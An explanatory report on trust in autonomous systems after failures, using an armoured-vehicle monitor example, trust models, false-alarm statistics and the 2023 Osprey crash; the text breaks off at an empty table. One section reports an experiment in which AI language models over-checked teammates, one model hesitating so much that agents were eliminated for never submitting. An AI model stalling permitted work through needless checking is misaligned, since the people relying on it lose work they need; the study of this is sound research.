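# Restoring trust in an autonomous system after a failure, and dividing decisions between people and machines

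## What does it mean to trust an autonomous system, and to lose that trust?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, judges or acts for some time without step-by-step human instruction. When it gives a wrong report or takes a wrong action, the people who depend on it usually trust it less. Someone then has to decide whether to try to win back that trust, a task researchers call trust repair, and how much the machine should still decide for itself. The research behind both decisions comes from psychology, engineering and the study of organisations, and much of it concerns older, simpler automated devices such as autopilots, alarms and factory controllers.

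A good running example is an armoured vehicle whose sensors record temperature, vibration and oil pressure. One morning, monitoring software uses these readings to report that the vehicle is fit. Forty kilometres out the gearbox seizes, and the crew has to wait for recovery on an exposed road. A week later the vehicle has been repaired, and the software again reports it fit. The crew may be stranded a second time, perhaps under fire, if they believe the report and it is wrong, but rejecting a correct report would mean leaving behind a working vehicle that somebody else was counting on.

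That decision depends partly on the crew's trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) that if either the uncertainty or the risk is removed, certainty and control replace trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. It is how far the monitor merits the crew's expectation, whatever the crew feels. Reliance is what the crew does, here either driving off based on the report or staying put. A crew can trust the monitor and still inspect the gearbox because regulations demand it, or distrust the monitor and drive anyway because no mechanic is available.

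Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's actual reliability in the current situation. A monitor may be excellent on engines and poor on gearboxes, or reliable in summer and erratic in the first hour of a freezing morning. Lee and See call trust that follows such differences specific. In their terms, trust has good resolution when a large change in reliability produces a comparably large change in trust. If a crew trusts a monitor that is right six times in ten about as much as one that is right nine times in ten, its trust has poor resolution, even if that level of trust suits one of the two monitors.

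| | Reliable monitor | Unreliable monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew trusts it** | The crew drives fit vehicles and holds back faulty ones | The crew drives a vehicle that is about to fail |
| **Crew distrusts it** | The crew strips down sound vehicles, or ignores a correct warning | The crew falls back on its own inspection, with good reason |

Trusting an unreliable monitor leads to what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call misuse, in which people rely too heavily on automation and may stop watching it properly. Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Distrusting a reliable monitor leads to disuse, in which people neglect a machine that would have helped. Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much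 of their benefit. A crew that ignores a correct warning can end up stranded just like a crew that believes a false assurance, so disuse is not always safer, even though it can look cautious.

Armed forces worry about both too much trust and too little. Defense One (2026) describes a West Point study of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation too much, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust its output too early. The study was designed to test, among other things, whether the pressures of battle make military personnel more willing to trust faulty output from a decision aid.

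The crew in the yard cannot tell which cell of the table it is in. Suppose the monitor's "fit" reports are right 99 times in 100 (an invented figure). A vehicle used every day will still break down three or four times a year after a "fit" report. One seized gearbox could therefore occur with a very good monitor or a very bad one, and the crew needs other evidence to tell which it has.

### What trust rests on

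The most widely used account of those grounds comes from research on people. In a 1995 paper on trust within organisations, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman named three: ability, integrity and benevolence. The crew's mechanic has ability if she is good at finding faults. She has integrity if she holds to principles the crew accepts, for instance by reporting what she found even when the commander wanted a different answer. She is benevolent if her motives match the crew's, so that she cares whether they get home.

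Lee and See adapt ability, integrity and benevolence to machines as performance, process and purpose, respectively. Performance is what the monitor does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, including whether its method of interpreting vibration is sensible for this gearbox on this terrain. Purpose is why the monitor exists and whether the crew is using it as its designers intended.

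Researchers disagree about how much of the original meaning of trust applies to machines. Ability carries over easily, but Kohn and colleagues judge that integrity and benevolence do not, and note that people may not perceive some machines as having either. Lee and See grant that automation has no intentions of its own, and that this is a problem because loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people. They respond that a machine still embodies its designers' intentions, and that users may read motives into it anyway, especially if it talks. Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, treat robots as tools and trust as a form of reliance, but allow that seeing a robot as an agent with good motives may help people work with it.

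Some experimental evidence suggests that people treat human and machine partners differently. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), whose work Lee and See review, had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller. Others believed they were handing it to another operator, but the same controller ran the pump. Trust was a stronger predictor of delegation when participants thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they themselves appeared. This may be because operators share responsibility with a human colleague but keep all of it when they delegate to a machine.

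Much of the dispute goes away for the vehicle crew once they consider the people behind the software. Somebody chose how much wear a vehicle can have before the monitor stops reporting it fit. If a fleet manager set that limit to keep as many vehicles as possible on the road, the crew has reason to doubt the monitor's reports, however accurate its measurements have been. They can ask who set the limit, and for whose benefit, without assuming that the software has wishes.

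Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds and can be volatile when it rests on only one. Trust can also come before any experience with a machine. In an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996), operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started out with high trust in that purpose. A crew with a newly fitted monitor may likewise be trusting a description, and the monitor's first breakdown may be the first real evidence the crew gets.

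### Kinds of failure

A trust violation is any act or failure of the system that lowers a user's trust. Tolmeijer and colleagues sort violations into four types by asking who acted, whether the system did what its makers intended, and whether, in hindsight, it should have done so. The seized gearbox could belong to any of the four.

A design failure occurs when the system works as its makers intended but they intended the wrong thing. For example, the green light may mean only "no engine fault found", while every crew reads it as "fit to drive". A system failure occurs when the machine does not do what its makers built it to do, as when a sensor cable breaks and the software goes on displaying yesterday's reading. An expectation failure occurs when the machine works properly but the user expected something else. If the maker never fitted a gearbox sensor, and said so, the machine was working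 correctly when it gave no warning about the gearbox. User failure covers what people do to the machine, by accident or on purpose, such as unplugging a sensor to stop it rattling. These types overlap. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that mistaken expectations often result from design failures and can lead to user errors.

They tried the scheme on a mobile robot that had worked in a care home for a little over a year in total, across three deployments. They scored each type of failure for frequency and for damage to trust, then multiplied the two scores. Software failures scored highest, at 9. The robot had asked for help with navigation 1,605 times, which is about once every two hours of operation, or one such failure for every seven interactions. Occasions when the robot did something people had not expected scored 8. These were rarer but got the top score for damage. Failures to do something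 expected scored 6. The figures are rough, and the paper describes some of them as informed guesses.

One of their examples also shows how hard it can be to sort failures by type. A participant called the robot "stupid" because it would start talking to a wall. Tolmeijer and colleagues count this as an expectation failure, but a misclassification caused it, and no designer wanted the robot to talk to a wall. By their own definitions, it looks at least as much like a system failure.

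Sorting failures by type matters because the types call for different responses and justify different losses of trust. A broken cable needs mending, a misleading light needs redesign, and a user who unplugs sensors needs training. If the crew expected too much of the monitor, it is still as reliable on engines as it was the day before, and losing trust in it generally would be a second error. However, all four types of failure look alike from the roadside.

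Across all these types, we can also distinguish an error of assessment from a choice that the user rejects. Suppose that the monitor estimated the chance of gearbox failure at one in a thousand when it was really one in ten. That is an error of assessment. It concerns the monitor's ability, and better sensors or models may fix it. Suppose instead that the monitor correctly estimated one in ten but still reported the vehicle fit, because its rules allow that much risk when a mission is urgent. The crew then objects to the risk that somebody chose to take with their safety. Lee and See draw on a similar contrast from research on organisations, between reliability at a task and agreement in values. They report that where someone has violated basic values, rules and legal guarantees do not restore trust and may damage it further. That finding concerns people, but if it also holds for machines,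 proving that the sensors are accurate will not satisfy a crew that objects to the rule.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it, most often from questionnaires in which people rate statements about the system. They also observe whether people follow the system's advice, how fast they respond and what they delegate to it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on trust in people and machines, lists reduced oversight as a behavioural sign of trust, so a researcher could count how often the crew opens the engine cover after a clean report. Less often, researchers look for signs of trust in skin conductance or brain activity.

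These measures frequently disagree. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it, and found that it was quite low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. This finding compares different people and does not show whether one crew's trust and reliance fall together after a breakdown. Results also vary between studies. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong link between stated trust and behaviour, and others in which the two did not match. Lee and See mention a case in which people said that they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more.

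Besides trust, people's reliance on a system depends on workload, risk, time pressure and confidence in their own skill, so a tired crew may skip an inspection whether or not it trusts the monitor. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) also points out that two people may both follow a machine's advice, one because it seems trustworthy and the other despite doubts.

Many trust questionnaires mix questions about attitude with questions about what a person intends to do, and occasional ratings can miss changes in trust from hour to hour. Kohn and colleagues complain that newcomers to the field too often write their own questions without validating them. Even established questionnaires need care. In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Wright, Fiore and colleagues reanalysed trust data by dividing the items in Jian and colleagues' widely used questionnaire between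 two underlying factors.

The Army has also tried to write its own trust questionnaire. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) had found that few American military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly; they tended instead to build reassuring features into the machine. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust, and an Army laboratory took on the work on AI-enabled armaments, including armed drones and four-legged robots that carry weapons. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for writing new questions. The existing scales were based mainly on answers from civilians, or from young personnel with little experience of soldiering, and they did not account for how trusting a weapon in battle differs from other kinds of trust.

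The data came from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live firing. Researchers asked the soldiers to choose between AI and a "battle buddy" for tasks in which a mistake could kill, such as staying concealed, giving covering fire or avoiding friendly fire. Some trust violations were equipment failures that the researchers had not planned. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and the armed robot malfunctioned before two of its six operators could complete a practice round.

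The laboratory then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together, on responses from three of the events. The answers formed four clusters. One concerned whether the machine follows the mission plan and functions properly, another its negligence or danger, and a third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because its questions were positive about trust but counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and they suspect that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. These problems are a reason not to use the questionnaire in another setting, such as with a crew judging a gearbox report, which does not have to choose who should cover its flank.

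A companion questionnaire comes closer to the crew's problem because it lets the stakes vary while the machine stays the same. A crew might reasonably rely on a report to drive across a training ground but refuse to act on the same report before a night convoy. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes asking 22 soldiers what percentage confidence an AI would have to report before they would act on its output. The questionnaire repeated the question for different targets and stages of an attack, and a pilot study with ten soldiers also varied the rules of engagement. The answers are still self-reports from very small groups.

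## How does a failure change what users believe and do?

A crew sets out with some expectation of how reliable its monitor is. If the gearbox seizes after a "fit" report, the crew looks for a cause, revises that expectation, and decides whether to drive on the next "fit" report or open the gearbox first. That choice affects what the crew later learns about the monitor. Researchers have studied all these steps, though mostly in laboratories, where participants who answer wrongly lose a few points or dollars rather than being stranded overnight with a broken-down vehicle.

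### What the user expected

Lee and See report that people who expect a machine to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it isn't. The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied how people choose between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. Participants chose whose future predictions would determine their reward. Those who had watched the algorithm at work were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

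Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and that the earlier evidence for general mistrust was mixed. People could therefore favour an algorithm at first and still turn away from it after seeing it err. There is also some doubt about whether people lose trust in machines faster than in other people. Lee and See note that in the pasteurisation study by Lewandowsky and colleagues, trust dropped quickly when the pump performed worse, whether participants thought a person or a controller was running it.

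The timing of a failure also matters, because an early failure helps form users' expectations. Lee and See cite work by Fox and Boehm-Davis (1998) in which a machine that started out unreliable earned less trust and less use even after it improved. Trust held up better when reliability started high and then declined. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, asked people to report their trust while they were working with a robot, and found that a questionnaire at the end of the run did not show the trust lost to early drops in reliability. If an army fits a new monitor and plans to fix its faults over the first few months, users may therefore trust and use the monitor less long after the faults are fixed, and a survey at the end of the year might not reveal the lost trust.

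### How trust falls after a fault

Much of the later research builds on a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray, in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

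Lee and See report that trust fell most right after the failure, fell somewhat further over later trials, and recovered gradually. They describe the pattern as exponential, which means that on each trial trust moves a roughly constant fraction of the remaining distance toward the level where it will settle. A crew may therefore go on trusting a monitor for some time after its sensors begin to deteriorate, and go on distrusting it after a mechanic has replaced them.

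Yang and colleagues tested an automated aid that failed far more often than twice in 60 trials. They showed 75 participants 150 pictures, then gave them 40 pairs and asked which picture in each pair they had seen before. Participants answered from memory, received the aid's recommendation, and answered again. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After each pair, participants rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

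A correct recommendation raised trust by between 1.2 and 1.9 points on average, depending on the participant's performance, and a wrong one lowered it by between 3.7 and 5.0. One wrong recommendation cancelled the gain from about two to four correct ones. The size of these changes did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the least reliable aid failed more often. By the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

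### Looking for a cause

Yang and colleagues also found that wrong recommendations damaged trust more when they led to wrong answers. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants had remembered the right answer but ended up with the wrong one after bad advice, compared with 3.7 points when they kept their right answer. The advice was equally wrong in both cases, and Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. People who followed the advice may also have trusted it more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. If the same bias operates in the field, a crew will judge the monitor more harshly when the gearbox seizes on an exposed road than when it seizes in the yard, even though the measurement error is the same.

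Errors that look easy to avoid seem to be especially damaging. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an automated aid for detecting targets and varied whether it erred on easy or difficult ones. People whose aid erred on easy targets trusted it less, and disagreed with it more on the difficult targets, where they most needed help. Yang and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. When the advice and the participant's final answer were both wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant had been right without help and by 4.2 if not. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

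This reaction makes sense when the adviser is a person. People generally learn the easy parts of a job first, so a mechanic who overlooks a flat tyre probably isn't much good at diagnosing bearings. A machine need not have learned in that order. The monitor may have no tyre sensor and still detect bearing wear that no mechanic could hear. A crew that stops trusting it because it missed the flat tyre has misread the evidence, unless the miss points to a wider fault, such as software that is dropping data from every sensor.

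People can also adjust to a fault they understand. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large fault with a constant error. They also report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. When a fault was permanent, trust declined only until operators understood it and learned to work around it. For example, a driver can correct for a gauge that always reads ten degrees too hot, but not for one that is sometimes two degrees off in either direction.

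In the pasteurisation plant, a failure in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Shaw (2022) reached a different result in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a study for the US Air Force. His team had 161 students supervise four simulated drones, whose software labelled vehicles as enemy or friendly. The students could check a photograph before accepting a label. For some of them, one drone was 70% accurate while the other three made no errors.

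Students who knew nothing about the drones' accuracy gave all four similar trust ratings and checked them at similar rates. The unreliable drone had lowered their trust in the reliable ones. When Shaw's team told students how accurate each drone was and gave them feedback after every response, their trust ratings differed more between drones, but their performance barely improved. Lee and Moray's result may have differed because the parts of a plant are easier to tell apart than four identical drones. Shaw suggests testing whether trust would be more specific to each drone in a mixed fleet.

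Whether blame for a failure should spread to other machines depends on the cause. When one of twelve vehicles breaks down, the crews of the other eleven learn a great deal about their own monitors if the cause was an error in the software that all twelve share, but little if it was a snapped cable.

### A model that counts successes and failures

Several researchers have tried to write down how expectation changes with each new experience. One of the simplest attempts is by Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They represent a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a Beta distribution, which is a way of spreading probability over the numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive quantities, *a* and *b*, determine its shape. Here *a* stands for the accumulated weight of good experience and *b* for the accumulated weight of bad. The model's prediction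 of trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The two weights can differ, and both the weights and the starting values of *a* and *b* vary from person to person.

In an example with invented numbers, a crew starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, a success has a weight of 1, and a failure has a weight of 4.

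| What has happened | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakdown | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| Then 8 successes | 16 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Then 8 more | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| A second failure | 24 | 10 | 0.71 |

It takes 16 successes to undo one failure. A second failure lowers trust less than the first, because the crew has more experience by then, but returning to 0.80 would again take 16 successes. To restore trust, *a* has to grow in the same proportion as *b*. The number of successes needed is therefore the failure weight divided by the success weight, multiplied by the ratio of *a* to *b* before the failure, which here is 4 × 4 = 16. In this model, the more people trusted a machine before a failure, the longer a full recovery takes. A crew whose trust stood at 0.95 would need 4 × 19 = 76 successes.

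The formula also predicts where trust will settle if the machine's reliability stays the same. With these weights, trust in a monitor that is right nine times in ten would settle at about 0.69, while trust in one that is right 99 times in 100 would reach 0.96. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, 0.69 is much too low. But a crew may care more about being stranded than about an uneventful drive, in which case the heavier weight for failures partly reflects the stakes.

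Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that detected threats. They predicted each person's trust from the drones' record, starting with weights typical of the other 38 people. They then adjusted those weights using the person's own trust ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial afterwards. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two older models, one of them by Lee and Moray, had errors of 0.101 and 0.139, but Guo and Yang had modified both to ignore the user's actions and use only the machine's performance. For most participants, failures had more weight than successes.

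These good results depend partly on people continuing to report their trust. When participants gave a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. The model also fit some people poorly. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators" because their trust swung up and down in ways that the drones' record did not explain. Another four participants reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

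The model does not account for the cause or severity of a failure. A snapped cable and a reckless safety limit both add 4 to *b*, and a breakdown in the yard counts the same as one under fire. Because the model uses only totals, a failure from three years ago has the same weight as yesterday's, and the order of events makes no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that early unreliability has a lasting effect.

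The lack of forgetting becomes a serious problem after long experience. A crew with *a* = 800 and *b* = 200 also has trust of 0.80, but one failure would hardly change it. If a software update made the monitor much worse, the crew would need dozens of failures to notice. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability is constant and each result is either right or wrong and known at once. But a crew often waits weeks to learn whether a "fit" report was right, and sometimes never finds out.

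### Does trust always fall faster than it rises?

Failures usually change trust more than successes do, as found by Lee and Moray and by Yang and colleagues. Careful reasoning would produce some of this difference, though it is often described as a bias. For example, a crew might think its monitor is equally likely to be a good one, right 99 times in 100, or a poor one, right 90 times in 100. A correct report is only 1.1 times as probable from the good monitor, so it is very weak evidence, while a wrong report is ten times as probable from the poor one. The crew would need about 24 correct reports in a row to cancel out a single error. Where failures are rare, each one is more informative than a success, so trust that fell and rose at equal speed would be poorly calibrated.

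The asymmetry can also disappear or reverse, as it does in Guo and Yang's model when trust is already low. If a crew has *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, its trust is 0.20. With the same weights as before, a failure lowers that trust by 0.06 and a success raises it by 0.07, because low trust has little room left to fall. Successes also raise trust more when people need the help. Yang and colleagues found that good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it saved participants from a wrong answer, but by 1.2 when they had already been right.

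Some failures go unnoticed and so don't lower trust. Lee and See point out that people may watch a highly trusted machine less closely, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The crew in the running example found out about the gearbox only because it seized. If the vehicle had been due for a new gearbox the next day, the mechanics might have scrapped the old one without looking inside, and the false report would have been counted as a success.

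It is also unclear at what point distrust sets in. Lee and See cite evidence that trust declines steeply once reliability drops below a certain level, but the estimates of that level range from 90% down to 60%, depending on the system and the setting. They conclude that no single figure will do, since the timing and consequences of failures matter too, along with what people expected. (Whether the failures are false alarms or missed faults makes a further difference, and so may anything the system communicates afterwards.)

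### From trust to reliance, and back again

A crew that has lost trust in its monitor still has to decide whether to drive, and what it does depends on the alternative. In experiments published in 1994, Lee and Moray found that operators tended to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual skill, and to take over when their self-confidence was greater. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with the simulated plant. Trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's general leaning for or against automation, accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. In the last experiment, operators also checked automation more often when they did not trust it.

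Lee and See describe a similar pattern outside the plant. Errors by a vehicle navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than in an unfamiliar one. But self-confidence can be misplaced. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. After the breakdown, a driver with twenty years' experience may therefore be quicker than a recruit to ignore the monitor, even if neither can hear a worn bearing.

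Soldiers who completely lose trust in a machine may not use it at all. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes SWORD, an armed robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Technical malfunctions had caused it to move unexpectedly, and although it was fully operational, soldiers did not trust it to work safely and never used it in the field. Hancock and colleagues also combined the results of earlier experiments and found that trust was more closely associated with a robot's performance than with the characteristics of its users or surroundings. This fits the SWORD case, although only ten papers supplied the correlations.

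People who stop using a machine also stop learning about it. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust did not fully recover in the 1992 experiment after reliability improved. An operator who was running a pump by hand couldn't see how well the automatic controller would have done. Small differences in trust can therefore grow, as when one operator trusts the controller slightly more, keeps it on, sees it succeed and comes to trust it more, while another switches it off and doesn't see how it would have performed.

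The vehicle crew has one advantage, because the monitor keeps issuing reports even when nobody acts on them. A crew that has gone back to its own inspections can compare its findings with those reports. But a report of "fit" is easy to check only if somebody drives the vehicle or opens the gearbox. If the crew takes another vehicle instead, it learns nothing about whether the report was right.

### When the user is another machine

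In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) used a survival game to test how six AI language models, rather than people, respond after a teammate fails. She defines trust as a reduction in how often an agent pays to check its teammates' work. Each of four agents held one part of a password. An agent could spend a coin to check another agent's part, and an agent that submitted a wrong password was eliminated. If no agent submitted one, the game eliminated an agent at random. The model under test played three of the agents, and a script controlled the fourth so that Chen could decide when it failed.

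When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%, compared with versions of themselves that had no memory of earlier games. When it was right for three games and then wrong twice, checking rose again. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 1.3 checks per game with a teammate that never failed and 2.5 with the one that did. As in the human results, trust took longer to return after a failure than it had taken to form. The models also differed, as the human results did, in which agents they distrusted. After a single early failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly checked the agent that had failed, whereas the two Claude models rechecked the whole team, much as Shaw's students lowered their trust in all four drones.

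Chen also found that the spacing of failures mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate after two failures in a row, but 24% after two failures several games apart, even though the second failure was more recent in the latter case. A model like Guo and Yang's, in which only the totals matter, would not predict this difference. An experiment on language models cannot show whether people respond to spacing in the same way. Even for the models, the evidence is thin, with five to ten runs per condition and puzzles that needed only simple arithmetic.

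One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, hardly reduced its checking even for a teammate that was always right. In the games where the teammate sometimes failed, 99% of its agents' eliminations happened because no agent would submit a password. Chen's game penalises hesitation heavily, so this result does not justify checking less in general. But a crew that strips down every gearbox while another unit waits for the vehicle faces a similar penalty.

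## Why do false alarms and missed faults matter in military vehicle monitoring?

The gearbox that seized after a "fit" report was a miss, a fault that occurred without a warning. Monitors also give false alarms, which are warnings when there is no fault. A model that only counts failures does not distinguish between these errors, but they affect a crew's trust differently. A crew stranded by a miss learns not to rely on the absence of a warning, while a crew that has stripped down three sound gearboxes after false alarms learns to doubt the warnings.

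### From sensor to warning

Health monitoring is the use of sensors and software to detect faults in a vehicle. It works in much the same way in armoured vehicles and aircraft. The software compares sensor readings with thresholds that engineers set. If a reading crosses its threshold, the software may combine it with others to diagnose the fault. For example, falling oil pressure and rising temperature together suggest a leak, while extra vibration at one gear's rotation frequency suggests damage to that gear. The software then warns the crew, who follow a checklist or decide for themselves what to do.

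Designers also decide how prominent each warning should be. The CV-22 Osprey is a US Air Force aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss of one Osprey describes three levels of cockpit message. An advisory is white text with no sound, a caution adds a tone and a light, and the most serious level adds a voice. The Osprey also records vibration in its gearboxes and engines, but the crew cannot see these data in flight because mechanics download them afterwards.

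A driver who sees a warning can usually stop within a minute, and then mainly risks being late or stranded. But a pilot has to keep flying with the suspect part still turning until they reach somewhere to land, perhaps an hour away. Guidance for aircrew therefore has to specify how urgent each warning is as well as what it means.

A low alarm threshold catches more faults but gives more false alarms, and a high one does the reverse, because readings from sound and worn gearboxes overlap. Vibration varies with load, speed and terrain, so a worn gearbox on a smooth road may vibrate no more than a sound one on a rough track. Only better sensors or better diagnosis can reduce both false alarms and missed faults. Where a missed fault could kill someone, engineers have good reason to set the threshold low.

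### How often is a warning true?

In an example with invented figures, an aircraft has a serious fault on one flight in 1,000. The monitor detects 95% of faults and gives a false alarm on 2% of the flights without one. Over 100,000 flights, we would expect these results:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No fault** | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

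Only 95 of the 2,093 warnings are true, or about 4.5%. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a fault after a warning:

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 0.045

The figure is so low because only one flight in 1,000 has a fault, so the 2% of fault-free flights that set off a false alarm far outnumber the 95% of faulty flights that set off a true one. Catching every fault would raise the share of warnings that are true to only 4.8%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth, with no change in detection, would raise it to about 32%.

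A fault is very unlikely when the same monitor gives no warning, since only five of those 97,907 flights have one, or about one in 20,000. A crew that ignores every warning will also be right more than 95% of the time, so its own experience will seem to justify the habit. But a 4.5% chance of losing the aircraft may still be reason enough to land, depending on the consequences of each kind of error.

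A second warning makes a fault much more likely if it comes from an independent source, such as a vibration sensor that confirms what an oil sensor has detected. If the second sensor has the same error rates, it will warn on about 90 of the 95 flights with a fault and on about 40 of the 1,998 without one. When both sensors warn, there is a fault about 69% of the time.

Independence here means that a false alarm from one sensor doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely when the aircraft is sound, and that the two sensors detect a real fault independently. Repeated warnings from one sensor rarely meet this condition. If a chafed cable caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another. Suppose half of all false alarms have a lasting cause like this and always recur, while the other half recur only 2% of the time. After one false alarm, the chance of another is then 51%.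 Two warnings from this sensor would indicate a real fault only about 8% of the time, compared with 69% for two independent warnings.

A crew that counts six warnings from one sensor as six separate pieces of evidence will be too confident that something is wrong. But the crew would also be wrong to blame the sensor just because the warning repeats, since a real fault can persist and keep triggering it.

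### Following warnings and relying on silence

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to alarms. Compliance is the tendency to act when a warning comes. Reliance, which they define more narrowly than usual, is the tendency not to act when there is no warning. A driver who stops when the oil light comes on is complying, and one who doesn't check the oil because the light has stayed off is relying.

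In theory, crews' compliance with warnings should depend only on how often the warnings are correct, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence means that nothing is wrong. False alarms would then make crews slower to respond to warnings, but they would still get on with other work between warnings. If the system missed faults, crews would still respond to warnings but would also keep checking the gauges themselves, which would take attention away from their other work.

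In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. Participants had to complete a demanding mission, search the ground and watch for faults in the drone's systems. One group had no fault monitor and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had monitors that were right only 60% of the time, one with a low threshold that produced false alarms and one with a high threshold that produced misses. The results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance. In two other experiments with simulated drones, people handled system failures worse when an unreliable monitor gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it missed faults.

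The separation between compliance and reliance may not be complete, however. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found in an experiment that misses reduced only reliance (trusting the system when it is silent), but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance (responding to its warnings). If that holds in the field, a crew that has had too many false alarms will ignore the warnings and also stop trusting the monitor when it is quiet. This may be because every false alarm interrupts the crew, whereas some misses go unnoticed.

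These experiments exaggerate how often monitors are wrong and how often faults occur. A monitor that is wrong 40% of the time is much worse than any an army should fit, and faults have to occur far more often in a laboratory session than on one flight in 1,000, or there would be nothing to measure. An afternoon's experiment also can't easily reproduce the experience of crews in the invented example, who would get 21 false alarms for every true warning. Many of them would finish their careers without seeing a true one.

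### The loss of an Osprey off Yakushima

On 29 November 2023, a CV-22B Osprey with the call sign Gundam 22 crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people on board. The first sign of trouble in its left gearbox had appeared in the cockpit 49 minutes earlier. It came from a simple automated detector, not AI, but the crew had to decide how to interpret the detector's warnings, much as the vehicle crew does with its monitor.

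Each of the Osprey's two rotors has a gearbox that transmits power from the engine. If one engine stops, a shaft through the wing lets the other drive both rotors, but nothing can take over from a broken gearbox. Inside each gearbox, three magnetic chip detectors collect steel particles from the oil. When debris connects a detector's electrodes, the system burns it away with an electric current. Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay*, an independent analysis of the crash, explains that engineers designed this feature to clear minor debris, but repeated burns can indicate the early stages of a failure.

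If the burn succeeds, a "chip burn" advisory appears in white text, without a tone, and stays until a crew member acknowledges it. If three attempts in a row fail, the debris is too large to burn, and a "chips" caution appears with a tone. The table lists the events in order, based on the U.S. Air Force board's report.

| Local time | Message | What the guidance required | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
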